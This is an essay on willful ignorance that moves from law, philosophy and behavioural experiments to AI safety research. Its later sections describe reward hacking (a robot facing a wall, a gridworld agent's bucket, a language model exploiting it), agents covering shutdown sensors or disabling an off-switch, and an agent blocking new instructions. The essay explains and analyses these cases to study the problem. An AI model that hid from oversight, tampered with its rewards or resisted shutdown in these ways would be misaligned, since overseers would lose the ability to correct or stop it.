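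Strict liability makes the firm pay for the harm whether or not it knew or was careful, so the firm has to weigh the cost of testing against the harm, and the court doesn't need to judge its decision. Free information regains the value it has in Good's theorem, because stopping the sale of a toxic batch now serves the firm's interests. However, a careful firm must also pay for harms that no test could have revealed, and the equivalent in criminal law would be to punish blameless people.

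Neither negligence nor strict liability works well against a firm that can't pay damages. If this firm had less than 13 to lose, it would do better to sell without testing, because its average loss of less than 2.6 wouldn't exceed the money it saved.

US patent law combines two of these rules. Firms that infringe a patent can owe ordinary damages whether or not they knew about it, so they have a reason to read patents and avoid infringement. But courts can increase the damages if a firm knew, which is a reason not to read them. Abolishing the increase would remove that reason, but it would also remove an extra deterrent to deliberate copying.

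### Are the willfully blind as culpable as those who know?

A rule that improves incentives may still be unfair if it punishes people more than they deserve. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch defends a limited form of the equal-culpability claim in his 2019 book *Criminally Ignorant*. He thinks courts may treat ignorant people as though they knew, but only if those people are as culpable as they would have been with knowledge. He argues that this depends on how seriously they breached a duty to inform themselves.

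In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Kennedy asked whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying in court is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He raised the possibility that culpability depends on a person's reasons for remaining ignorant, citing David Luban, or only on the justification for the conduct, citing Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan.

A person who only suspects a harm seems less blameworthy than one who knows about it. Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, discuss an example from the philosopher Rik Peels in which a father gives his daughter chocolate that turns out to be poisoned. He is blameless if he had no reason to suspect the poison. If he had heard that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood and had noticed that the bar was open, he is partly to blame, but less so than if he had known. The example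 doesn't settle how blameworthy willful blindness is, because the father takes no steps to avoid finding out.

Some philosophers hold that a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one only if she would have done the same thing with full knowledge. A smuggler who stays ignorant only to have a legal defence meets this condition, but someone who avoids finding out because the truth would stop her does not. On this view she is less culpable than a person who knows and carries on, even though she would not have caused the harm had she known. A court that wanted to prevent the harm would have more reason to make her find out than to make the smuggler do so.

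Experiments reviewed in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) suggest that most people blame the willfully ignorant less than those who knew, but more than those who were ignorant by accident. Participants seem to infer that someone who avoids information already suspects something, would have acted the same way if informed, and cares little about others. In one study, they thought a chief executive who had chosen not to learn about a product's harms would have been more likely to launch it anyway. Whether the ignorance was willful mattered less to participants when the experimenters specified what the person would have done if informed. People also assigned less blame when finding out would have been costly.

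The inference about the chief executive is reasonable for people who avoid information because it wouldn't change their decision, but wrong for those who avoid it because it would. There is laboratory evidence that some people use ignorance as an excuse for selfish choices, so observers may often misjudge why someone avoided information. The experiments on blame measure how much people blame others, which may differ from how much blame is deserved.

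Licon (2025), in *You Oughta Know*, considers people who would stop doing something if they knew it was wrong. In one example, Winston enjoys meat but suspects that eating it is wrong. He throws away leaflets on the subject and hides from a vegan friend at mealtimes because he expects that the arguments would persuade him to give up meat. Licon argues that Winston is morally obliged to acquire the knowledge he is avoiding if he can get it and is aware that it would move him to do what morality requires. There are exceptions, such as when knowing and acting on the information would cause more suffering than it prevented.

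Licon distinguishes this from ordinary culpable ignorance. A surgeon who neglects to learn a safer technique lacks knowledge she needs to avoid harming her patients, whereas Winston needs knowledge to motivate him. This makes the obligation unusual, since a person who would carry on whatever he learned has no such duty to find out, although he may be worse in other respects.

The argument relies heavily on the premise that it is wrong to avoid knowledge that would make one act rightly. Someone who thinks Winston's only duty is to stop eating meat could reply that he can do so without reading anything. Licon answers that Winston, given his psychology, needs the knowledge in order to act. Another problem is that people who deceive themselves most thoroughly can escape the obligation most easily. Licon accepts that people can deceive themselves without realising it, and that they aren't culpable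 when this happens. If Winston no longer recognised that the leaflets would change his mind, he wouldn't meet the awareness condition, much as a defendant with no strong suspicion doesn't meet the first part of the *Global-Tech* test.

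## Do people avoid facts that would oblige them to act differently?

Licon's Winston, who throws away leaflets that might turn him against meat, is fictional, but experimenters have been putting real people in a similar position since the mid-2000s, usually with a few dollars at stake. About four in ten participants decline to find out how their choice will affect someone else, though many of them don't seem to be looking for an excuse to act selfishly.

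### Six dollars or five

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had one person, the dictator, choose between two ways of paying herself and an anonymous recipient. Option A paid her $6 and option B paid her $5. The recipient's payment under each option depended on which of two equally likely versions of the game they were playing. Each cell gives the dictator's payment first, then the recipient's.

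| | Conflicting interests | Aligned interests |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
| B | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

In the baseline treatment, dictators knew they were playing the conflicting version, and 74% of them gave up a dollar so that the recipient would get $5. In another treatment, the dictator saw only her own payments and could click a button to see the recipient's. Clicking cost nothing, and the recipient never learned whether she had clicked. Only 56% of dictators clicked. *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013) counts the 44% who stayed ignorant together with those who looked, found a conflict and took the $6 anyway. The two groups made up 53% of the dictators, compared with the 26% who chose selfishly in the baseline.

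This is hard to explain if dictators care only about who gets how much. Anyone who chooses B in the baseline gives up $1 so that the recipient gets $4 more, so she must value the recipient's dollars at least a quarter as much as her own. Suppose she values them half as much. If she takes A without looking, the outcome is worth 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 to her on average. If she clicks, she can take A when interests align and B when they conflict, which is worth 8 on average. So only the 26% who would take the $6 regardless should have had no reason to click.

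Dana and his co-authors argued that uncertainty gives people "moral wiggle room" to act selfishly. They concluded that many people are fair in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. The 53% overstates the harm, because a dictator who takes the $6 without looking has an even chance of giving the recipient $5.

### How often people decline to look

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variations of this experiment. On average, 40% of participants avoided the information. Giving people the option to avoid it lowered the share of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, from 55% to 39% according to Linh Vu's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The data came from 22 articles, eight of them unpublished, according to the British Psychological Society. Most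 of the studies took place in Germany and the United States.

If everyone who declined to look would have taken the larger payment anyway, the share of altruistic choices would have stayed at 55%. It fell by 16 points, which suggests that about two in five of those people would have chosen altruistically if told the facts. For them, the recipient's payment was a constraining signal. This estimate assumes that the people who did look behaved as they would have if simply told.

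Rates of ignorance vary widely around the average. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found rates between 16% and 73% in 14 of the published studies, with a median of 44%. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the original finding under double-blind conditions, with 53% of dictators staying ignorant. By contrast, Balafoutas, Sandakov and Zhuravleva (2021), in *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game*, found almost no avoidance when participants played officials who took bribes from two firms and could stay ignorant of the effects on citizens.

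How many people stay ignorant depends partly on details that have little to do with morality. In one recent experiment, about 70% of dictators stayed ignorant when they chose on the usual single screen, but only about 30% did when they had to decide on a first screen whether to look, before coming to the payments on a second. An older experiment by Grossman found almost no difference between one screen and two. However, far fewer people in his experiment stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively, and fewer still when the computer revealed the payments unless they objected.

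In *I Didn't Know Either*, Hua (2025) tested whether people's choice to stay ignorant depends on how many others do the same. Dictators first guessed how many people in a similar experiment had looked. Some then learned that 10%, 30% or 70% had stayed ignorant, figures taken from real experiments. They were more likely to look if they heard that most others had looked. Those who had expected widespread ignorance changed their behaviour only when told that just 10% had stayed ignorant. Hua found no sign that people convinced themselves that ignorance was common in order to excuse their own.

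People occasionally use ignorance to be generous. Grossman and Hua describe experiments in which some participants avoided learning their own payoffs so they would not be tempted to act selfishly, like the partners in Hoffman and colleagues' model who cooperate without looking. This behaviour is rare and often disappears when the wording or incentives change slightly.

### Lunch, supermarkets and doorbells

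The same thing can happen when people risk harming only themselves. For *Strategic Self-Ignorance* (2013), Thunström, Nordström and colleagues invited 148 people in Stockholm to fill in a survey over lunch. Participants chose between chicken with bulgur and roast beef with glass noodles, knowing that one meal contained 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which. The control group then learned the answer. Each member of the treatment group instead picked up one of two folded sheets of paper, knowing that one gave the answer and the other didn't. Everyone could then switch meals.

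In the treatment group, 54 of 93 people, or 58%, took the sheet without the answer. Taking it was no easier than taking the other sheet, so laziness can't explain the choice. The researchers weighed the leftovers to measure how much people ate. Among those who had first chosen the 900-calorie meal, the treatment group ate an average of 676 calories and the control group 558. Assignment to the groups was random, so this is good evidence that being able to avoid the information led people to eat more. Within the treatment group, those who took the sheet without the answer ate 798 calories and those who took the other sheet ate 546, but that larger gap may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each sheet.

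These diners seem to have stayed ignorant so that they could carry on as before, unlike the woman who avoids learning that a treat is fairly harmless because she would then eat it. There is weaker evidence that they did so because of a conflict with their later selves. Thunström and colleagues estimated each person's impatience from hypothetical choices between sums of money, and they found the predicted link between impatience and ignorance only after dropping five extreme values.

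In two field experiments on charity, some people avoided being asked to give. In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket. Some only rang the bell, and others also said "please give". The spoken request greatly increased giving, but when one entrance had no bell ringer, many shoppers went out of their way to use it. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier left flyers on some doorknobs giving the exact time of a fundraiser's visit. The flyers reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%, mainly because there were fewer donations under $10.

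Many of the donors who stayed away when they could avoid being asked would apparently have given because they found it hard to refuse someone in person. They could predict this and avoid the encounter. But they were avoiding a person as well as information, so these experiments provide weaker evidence than the laboratory ones about what people do when nobody is watching.

### How can a chosen excuse work?

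A dictator knows that she chose not to click the button, so it is odd that her ignorance makes her feel better about taking the money. Grossman and van der Weele explain this with a model in which a person judges her own character from her behaviour. The judge is in effect a later self, who remembers what she knew and did but can only infer her motives.

In the model, she can help others at a cost of c. Her help brings them a benefit W, which is w with probability p and otherwise zero, and she can find out which before deciding. If finding out is free, her utility is

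a(θW − c) + μE[θ | what she knew and did].

Here a is 1 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't, and θ, from 0 to 1, measures how much she cares about others. The last term is her self-image (the value of θ that the judge would infer) multiplied by μ, which is how much she cares about her self-image.

Suppose c = 15, w = 25, p = 80% and μ = 8. People's values of θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from a few entirely selfish people who look out of curiosity and never help. In one equilibrium, everyone else with θ below 0.4 stays ignorant and doesn't help, while everyone with θ above 0.4 looks and helps if it will do any good.

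Those who stay ignorant have an average θ of 0.2, so ignorance brings an image worth 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. Those who look have an average of about 0.7, which is worth 5.6. But a person who looks, learns that her help would be useful and refuses has an image worth nothing, because only the entirely selfish do that. Three people with different values of θ would face these choices:

| θ | If she looks and help would be useful, she | Utility from looking | Utility from not looking |
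|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | refuses | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.39 | helps | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | helps | 5.6 | 1.6 |

If the person in the middle row looks, she has a one-in-five chance of learning that help would be useless, in which case she gets the good image without having to help. Otherwise she will help, which is worth only 0.39 × 25 − 15 + 5.6 = 0.35 to her. She stays ignorant to avoid having to help, and she can truthfully tell herself that she would have helped if she had known. If she didn't care about her image, looking would never leave her worse off.

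Ignorance is only a partial excuse, since people who choose it look worse than average, though better than those who knowingly refuse to help. The model also has an equilibrium in which choosing ignorance looks so bad that nobody who cares about others does it when finding out is easy. The model doesn't determine which of the two equilibria will occur.

Grossman and van der Weele tested the model in two experiments. In the first, some dictators could look before choosing, as usual. Others first had to state what they would do in each version of the game and could look only afterwards, when the information could no longer change their decision. Only 26% of this second group stayed ignorant, compared with 54% of the first. If people wanted information only to make better choices, the second group would have been less interested in it. Ignorance was no longer useful to the second group as an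 excuse, because they had already revealed what they would do in a conflict. Part of the difference may instead have arisen because stating two choices made them pay more attention to the payments.

In the second experiment, 4 of 33 dictators (12%) paid half a euro to avoid finding out. With so few people, the true share could be from 4% to 28%, but inattention can't easily explain why they paid. When looking was free, 11 people stayed ignorant. Three of them said they didn't want a bad conscience, and two said they wanted to avoid "having to be nice". Recipients also rated selfish dictators as more social when those dictators had chosen without looking, which fits the model's assumption about image.

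### Unpleasant beliefs

People also avoid facts that make no moral demands on them. Golman and colleagues describe an "ostrich effect" in which investors avoid looking at their portfolios when the stock market is down. Economists explain such behaviour with belief-based utility, the value people get from holding certain beliefs apart from anything those beliefs help them do.

Whether people who care about their beliefs avoid information depends on the shape of the function that turns beliefs into utility, as Bénabou and Henkel (2025) note in *Identity as Self-Image*. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 64% chance that she is healthy, and that believing she is healthy with probability p gives her peace of mind worth 10√p. Her peace of mind is now worth 8. After a test, it would be worth either 10 or 0, which averages 6.4, so she would rather not know unless the result would help her in other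 ways worth more than 1.6. If her peace of mind were worth 10p, the test would make no difference to it on average. If it were worth 10p², it would be about 4.1 now and average 6.4 after the test, so she would want the test even if the result had no other use.

Guilt can give people a reason to avoid information. In Thunström and colleagues' model, a diner feels guilty about eating more of an unhealthy meal than she thinks she should, and less guilty if she only suspects the meal is unhealthy. If her guilt fell in proportion to the probability that the meal is unhealthy, she would always want to know the calorie count. She avoids it only if staying ignorant reduces her guilt more than proportionally. Grossman and van der Weele acknowledge that such guilt could produce some of the same behaviour as their model. Their experiments do not fully separate a wish to think well of oneself from a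 wish to avoid feeling bad.

This kind of avoidance doesn't necessarily change what people do. An investor who avoids checking her account in a bad week may not have been planning to sell.

### Excuses, hard choices and inattention

Vu and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that some people avoid information to have an excuse for acting selfishly. People who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to act altruistically than people who were given the information. If everyone who didn't look had just been distracted, the two groups should have been equally altruistic. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* adds that 36% of those who looked still knowingly took more money at their partner's expense. Vu and her co-author Margarita Leib acknowledge in the article that some people may have missed the button that revealed the information.

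The seven-point difference doesn't show that the rest wanted an excuse, since it could also arise if selfish people skipped the button because the answer wouldn't have changed their choice. We also can't learn much from the fact that ignorant dictators usually take the $6. Without the information, A pays the dictator more and the recipient can expect $3 either way, so anyone who doesn't look, for whatever reason, might as well take A.

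Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, used a control condition to separate image concerns from other reasons for avoiding information. The decision-maker faced the same options and the same hidden information, but a third person received the money that would have gone to her. She couldn't use ignorance as an excuse for selfishness because neither option paid her anything. Over six studies with 6,421 participants, people avoided information more often when their own money was at stake, so image concerns explained some of the avoidance. They explained less than half as much as researchers would have inferred from the usual comparison between the share who stay ignorant and the share who choose selfishly when informed. In an earlier version of the paper, Exley and Kessler reported that 66% to 81% of the avoidance remained when image couldn't be the reason.

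This method assumes that choosing between two other people doesn't create new reasons to avoid information. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) had reason to doubt this. They collected data from 878 people over several days and gave each person three kinds of choice. Participants stayed ignorant in 22.5% of the choices where they divided money between themselves and a charity, 20.4% of those between a fair and an efficient division between two charities, and 13.5% of those where one option gave more to a charity at nobody's expense.

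Comparing the first two figures, as Exley and Kessler would, suggests that excuses explain only about 9% of the ignorance in choices involving one's own money. But the people behind the two figures were often different. Some participants stayed ignorant only when choosing between the two charities, perhaps because they didn't want to decide between fairness and efficiency. tho Pesch and colleagues therefore looked at what each person did across all three situations:

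| Where the person stayed ignorant | Share of ignorant choices when own money was at stake | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only when own money was at stake | 41% | An excuse, or no interest in the answer |
| In both choices with a trade-off | 19% | Dislike of hard choices |
| In all three situations | 33% | Inattention or lack of interest |

About half of the people in the first row had given to the charity when they could see all the payments, but took more for themselves when they could avoid looking. This group accounts for 21% of the ignorant choices and best fits the idea of moral wiggle room. Most of the others in that row were selfish either way. They may have wanted to feel better about being selfish, or may have had no use for the information.

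On this evidence, a wish for an excuse explains between a fifth and two-fifths of the ignorance in these experiments. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because participants in this study stayed ignorant much less often than usual, and those who dropped out were less generous than those who finished.

The effects of screen layout also suggest inattention, though they don't rule out that people want an excuse. Grossman and Hua report that people readily override a default of ignorance once ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice. A default may therefore give people an excuse as well as making it easy to do nothing, but the Stockholm diners had no default to use as an excuse.

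### Agents with no conscience to protect

Most of the psychology here doesn't directly apply to an agent that doesn't feel guilt or judge its own character. Such an agent has no reason to pay half a euro to avoid having to be nice. The 40% figure also doesn't indicate how often it would avoid information, since changing the screen can more than halve the rate even among people.

The same arithmetic applies, however, when the judge is an outsider instead of one's own self-image. Suppose an auditor scores a firm at 5.6 for helping when it knows that help is needed, 5.6 for looking and finding that help would be useless, 1.6 for doing nothing in ignorance, and 0 for knowingly refusing. Firms with the same costs and concern for others as the people in the table above would face the same choices, and could avoid the facts without feeling anything. If the auditor scored avoidable ignorance at 0,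 all three firms would look. The one with a θ of 0.2 would still refuse to help, so looking would not improve its behavior.

A machine may also fail to consult a source through inattention, because nothing in its training made consulting it worthwhile. An observer could easily mistake this for avoidance, in language models as much as in people. To check, a tester could use Exley and Kessler's method and offer the same source when nothing in it could stop the agent. A tester could also vary the timing, as in Grossman and van der Weele's experiment. If an agent ignores a source before it acts but consults it once its choice is fixed, inattention is a less likely explanation.

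## When would a learning system block its own inputs?

Even a learning system with no conscience can score higher by covering its own camera if its score depends on what the camera shows, or if something in the image would make it halt before earning its full reward. The system doesn't have to foresee the halt, because training can reinforce covering the camera without any planning by the system.

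### The robot that closes its eyes

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. Such a robot might close its eyes, or hide whenever people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. Its designers want a clean office, but they have to compute the reward from the robot's partial and imperfect view of it. In principle, some reward function based on actions and observations always matches the true objective, but Amodei and colleagues note that it is often too complicated to use.

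A robot vacuum cleaner might earn one point for every second in which its camera image contains no dirt. If a run lasts an hour and the robot needs 40 minutes to clean the room, with dirt in view until it finishes, cleaning earns 1,200 points and facing a blank wall for the whole hour earns 3,600. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) analyses a household robot that chooses which rooms to clean. The reward its designers give it can be exploited exactly when that reward ranks two of the choices in the opposite order from the true objective. The vacuum cleaner's reward does this by ranking the wall above the clean room.

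Designers sometimes cap rewards to discourage bizarre strategies with enormous payoffs. A cap of one point per second would change nothing here, since facing the wall never earns more than that. Capping the total reward for the run at 1,200 would make cleaning and facing the wall equally rewarding, and even a tiny penalty for using electricity would then make facing the wall the higher-scoring option.

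The robot loses points whenever dirt appears in its image, even if the dirt doesn't stop it from doing anything. Good's theorem doesn't apply because seeing the dirt itself lowers the score, much as learning the murderer's name spoils a detective story.

### Delusion boxes and buckets

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau described a more general version of the problem. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before they reach it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at every step. They asked what four idealised agents would do with it.

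A learning agent might have a box that lets it program its own observations. If the agent maximises reward, and receives the reward as part of its observations, it will use the box to set the reward permanently to the maximum. It will do so, at the latest, once it thinks the probability that it has the box is above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects otherwise, as a fraction of the maximum. If r is one-half, the threshold is two-thirds. An agent that judges from its observations whether it has reached a goal will feed itself the shortest sequence that counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its next observation will feed itself something predictable. Only an agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment will avoid using the box constantly, because signals it has programmed itself teach it little.

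The goal-seeker and the predictor blind themselves to the world, but the reward-maximiser can fake its reward and keep watching everything else. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter an agent's code. Under some conditions, a reward-maximiser with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive. Such an agent would have a strong reason to notice someone coming to switch it off, so an agent that tampers with its own reward won't necessarily block stop signals. These arguments concern ideal agents that no computer could run exactly.

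*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a simulated agent moves around a board one square at a time and waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. On one square the agent puts a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. The researchers trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

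Leike and colleagues concede that the task can seem unfair. Nothing in the reward distinguishes the bucket from a sprinkler that really waters everything. The experiment therefore shows which behaviour the reward favours, but gives no evidence that either algorithm preferred ignorance.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. A vacuum cleaner built this way would gain nothing by turning to the wall, because its model would still contain the dirt it saw a minute ago. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard argues that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report that agents with a model and a preset reward function are much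 less prone to hijack their reward signal. An agent that learns its reward function may still have a reason to corrupt the data it learns from, but that incentive shrinks drastically if the agent can check the data against several sources.

Exploits of this kind are still common enough that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats them as an everyday practical problem. One of its examples is a robot that triggers a sensor without doing its task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the tomato task without describing the goal or the rewards. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 for plants that looked watered but only 3.41 for plants that were. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. Çağatan and Zhao read GPT-5-mini's result as consistent with exploiting the bucket, but it is weak evidence of deliberate blinding. Full use of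 the bucket would have scored about 55, so GPT-5-mini can't have spent most of its time there, and a model that doesn't know the goal may wander onto the bucket's square by accident.

### A stop that counts only if the agent sees it

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. Their model has three steps:

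1. The agent takes a first action.
2. The programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation that indicates which.
3. The agent takes a final action, which may be to shut down.

If the agent doesn't observe a press, its utility comes from its ordinary task. If it observes one, it gets a fixed utility c for shutting down and less for anything else, so it always shuts down. But its first action can change how likely it is to observe a press.

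Suppose the task is worth 10 and the agent has a 40% chance of observing a button press. Covering the button's sensor takes effort, which lowers the value of the task to 9, but it cuts the chance of observing a press to zero. If c is the value to the agent when it observes a press, leaving the sensor alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4c, or 6 + 0.4c, and covering it is worth 9. Covering the sensor is therefore better for the agent whenever c is below 7.5.

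Theorem 1 in the paper gives the general rule. Let v be the value of the task after the agent interferes, χ the cost of interfering, δ the amount by which interfering lowers the chance of observing a press, and q the chance of not observing a press if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent will interfere if

c < v − qχ/δ.

In the example this is 9 − (0.6 × 1)/0.4 = 7.5.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite mistake of setting c too high, which gives the agent a reason to get itself switched off. Suppose it can also misbehave in a way that lowers its payoff by 1 and raises the chance of a press to 90%. Misbehaving is then worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c.

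| Utility of shutting down (c) | Leave the sensor alone | Cover the sensor | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 7.5 | 9 | 9 | 7.65 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 9 | 11.7 |

The agent neither covers the sensor nor provokes a press if c is between 7.5 and 10.2. That range narrows as interference reduces the agent's reward by less. If each action reduced it by only 0.1, c would have to lie between 9.75 and about 10.02. Designers would have to set c almost exactly equal to the value of the uninterrupted task, which is the idea behind utility indifference. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) warns that the right compensation for a learning agent is hard to compute.

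The agent in this model prefers to shut down once it has observed a press, unlike the drilled workshop operator. The agent is closer to Rabin's agent with a moral constraint, who gains by not learning that her rule applies.

Soares and colleagues give deceiving the programmers and physically blocking the button as examples of interference. Covering the sensor works just as well in their model because utility depends on the observation. If utility depended instead on whether someone had really pressed the button, an agent with a covered sensor would keep working through every press and get less than c each time, so it would always do better to leave the sensor alone. But preventing the press would still be worth 9, so a low c would still give the agent a reason to interfere with the programmers.

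### Avoidance without a plan

The agent in the shutdown model calculates ahead, but a learning system can reach the same behaviour by trial and error. An episode is one run of the task, and its return is the total reward from that run. Suppose a machine's average returns match the insured workshop operator's payoffs, so that it earns 6 in episodes where it looks at the lamp and halts if the lamp is lit, and 7.6 in episodes where it doesn't look.

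Say the policy looks with probability p at the start of each episode, where p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and θ is a number that training adjusts. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, make actions more likely if they lead to higher returns. With a step size of 1, the average update is

θ → θ + p(1 − p)(6 − 7.6).

If p starts at 50%, it falls to 40% after one update, 16% after five and 8% after ten. Real training is noisier, because a single episode without looking might return either 10 or −2, but p still falls on average. The update doesn't refer to the lamp or to halting, and the machine needs no model of either.

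A system can learn to block an input only if its policy can affect whether it receives that input. If engineers bolt the camera so that it always faces the lamp, training can't reinforce turning the camera away, but it could still reinforce other ways of keeping the lamp out of the picture, such as working behind a cabinet.

The policy must also try not looking before it can learn to do so. A policy that nearly always looks changes slowly, because the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero. A policy that starts by looking 90% of the time drops below 50% after nine updates, while one that starts at 99.9% takes more than 600. Çağatan and Zhao's experiments suggest that early discoveries strongly affect what language models learn. They trained models of several sizes on other gridworld tasks, and the models usually settled on the first rewarding shortcut they found without discovering the safe route.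 Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it. A model may therefore never learn to look away if it never happens to try it, though it could learn quickly if it tries early.

Finally, halts must lower the return. If the machine bore the full loss of 20 from a faulty job, episodes without looking would average only 4, and training would favour looking. Another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds contains a constraining signal that a reward-seeking agent should benefit from seeing. Taking a shortcut carries a penalty of 30 if a supervisor is present and none otherwise, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Without the signal, they would have faced an average penalty of 15 for the shortcut, so the signal helped them take it without being penalised.

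Their off-switch task is closer to the lamp. The agent's route to a goal worth 50 points crosses a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted. If interrupted, it is held there until the episode ends and loses 1 point per step. It can disable the interruption first by stepping on a button, which makes its route longer. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow didn't. Pressing the button disables the interruption instead of hiding from it, but both are favoured because the agent gets a higher return when it isn't interrupted.

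### Learners that ignore interruptions

Theory had predicted Rainbow's indifference. MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) summarises work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some algorithms already have this property, including Q-learning, on which Rainbow builds. Others, such as Sarsa, need only a simple change.

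The difference lies in how an algorithm values an action that leads to further choices. Suppose a robot can take a path past the lamp, which earns 10 unless its overseer stops it, or a detour out of sight of the lamp, which earns 9. The overseer stops it on 40% of trips past the lamp, and a stopped trip earns nothing. The path therefore earns 6 on average, so an algorithm that compares average returns will favour the detour. Q-learning values the path at 10, the return from the best action at the next step, which is to carry on. It favours the path because this estimate leaves out the chance that the overseer will substitute a different action.

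*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to many kinds of override, including action filters and hardware faults. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can avoid being overridden. It can steer towards situations with less interference, for instance by hiding from oversight, or it can choose actions or a policy structure that won't trigger an override in the moment.

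| What the algorithm maximises | Example | Can it learn to avoid overrides? |
|---|---|---|
| The total reward it actually receives | Evolution strategies | Yes, in both ways |
| Value if the best next action follows | Q-learning | No |
| Value if its own chosen next action follows | "Virtual" Sarsa | No |
| Value given the next action actually carried out | "Empirical" Sarsa | Yes, by steering towards other situations |

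Langlois and Everitt use two versions of Sarsa to show that the dividing line is not, as earlier researchers had thought, whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (as Sarsa does) or about the best possible policy (as Q-learning does). They also mention an experiment by Saunders and others in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter on its actions.

A drawback of indifference to overrides is that an agent that ignores every change to its actions also fails to learn that it is damaging itself. The guarantee also depends on implementation details, such as what the robot's log records. If the log records "carry on" when the overseer has in fact made the robot stop, Q-learning will average the 10s and the zeros into a value of 6 for carrying on, and the robot will favour the detour after all. Leike and colleagues had to adjust Rainbow so that it learned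 from the action actually taken, and they say their result depends on this.

An agent that is indifferent to interruptions can still block its own inputs if its objective depends on what it observes. For example, the same algorithm that ignored the off switch also put the bucket over its head.

Leike and colleagues say that policy-gradient methods aren't safely interruptible without modification. Çağatan and Zhao trained their language models with a policy-gradient method that compares whole attempts at a task by their total reward. The proofs about Q-learning therefore don't show that language-model agents trained this way are safely interruptible.

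A system can also appear indifferent to interruption because it doesn't recognize it. In Çağatan and Zhao's version of the off-switch task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score because it didn't resist interruption. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect, and when it was interrupted, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

### The hot stove effect

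A learner can also stop gathering information when more of it would help. Learning researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

Suppose a machine can check a warning feed before each job. Skipping the feed always returns 5, while checking it returns 10 on 60% of jobs and nothing on the rest, an average of 6. The machine starts by checking and continues as long as its average return from checking is at least 5. In 40% of cases, the first check returns nothing and the machine never checks again. Other machines stop later, after an unlucky run. In all, two-thirds of such machines eventually stop checking for good, even though checking returns more on average.

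The machine collects new evidence only about what it continues to do. Further checks will correct the mistake if it overrates the feed, but if it underrates the feed and stops checking it, the mistake will never be corrected. Ring and Orseau give an extreme case in which the environment briefly deletes an agent's program whenever the agent takes a certain action. An agent that values its own survival will at some point stop taking that action forever, so it would not detect whether the action had since become harmless.

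A tester could distinguish this habit from avoidance that increases reward by forcing the machine to check the feed for a few hundred episodes. If the avoidance is only a habit, the machine's average would move back towards 6, and it would probably keep checking by itself. The test would not change the behaviour of the machine that earns 6 when it checks and 7.6 when it doesn't, since the extra episodes would only confirm that checking lowers its reward.

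### The next instruction

The problem takes a different form in language models that follow instructions, because a new message can change what the agent is supposed to do. In 2025 Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argued that an agent whose top priority is its last instruction has a reason not to receive the next one. An agent told to fetch coffee might be told to do something else before it finishes, so the surest way to complete the task is to block new instructions.

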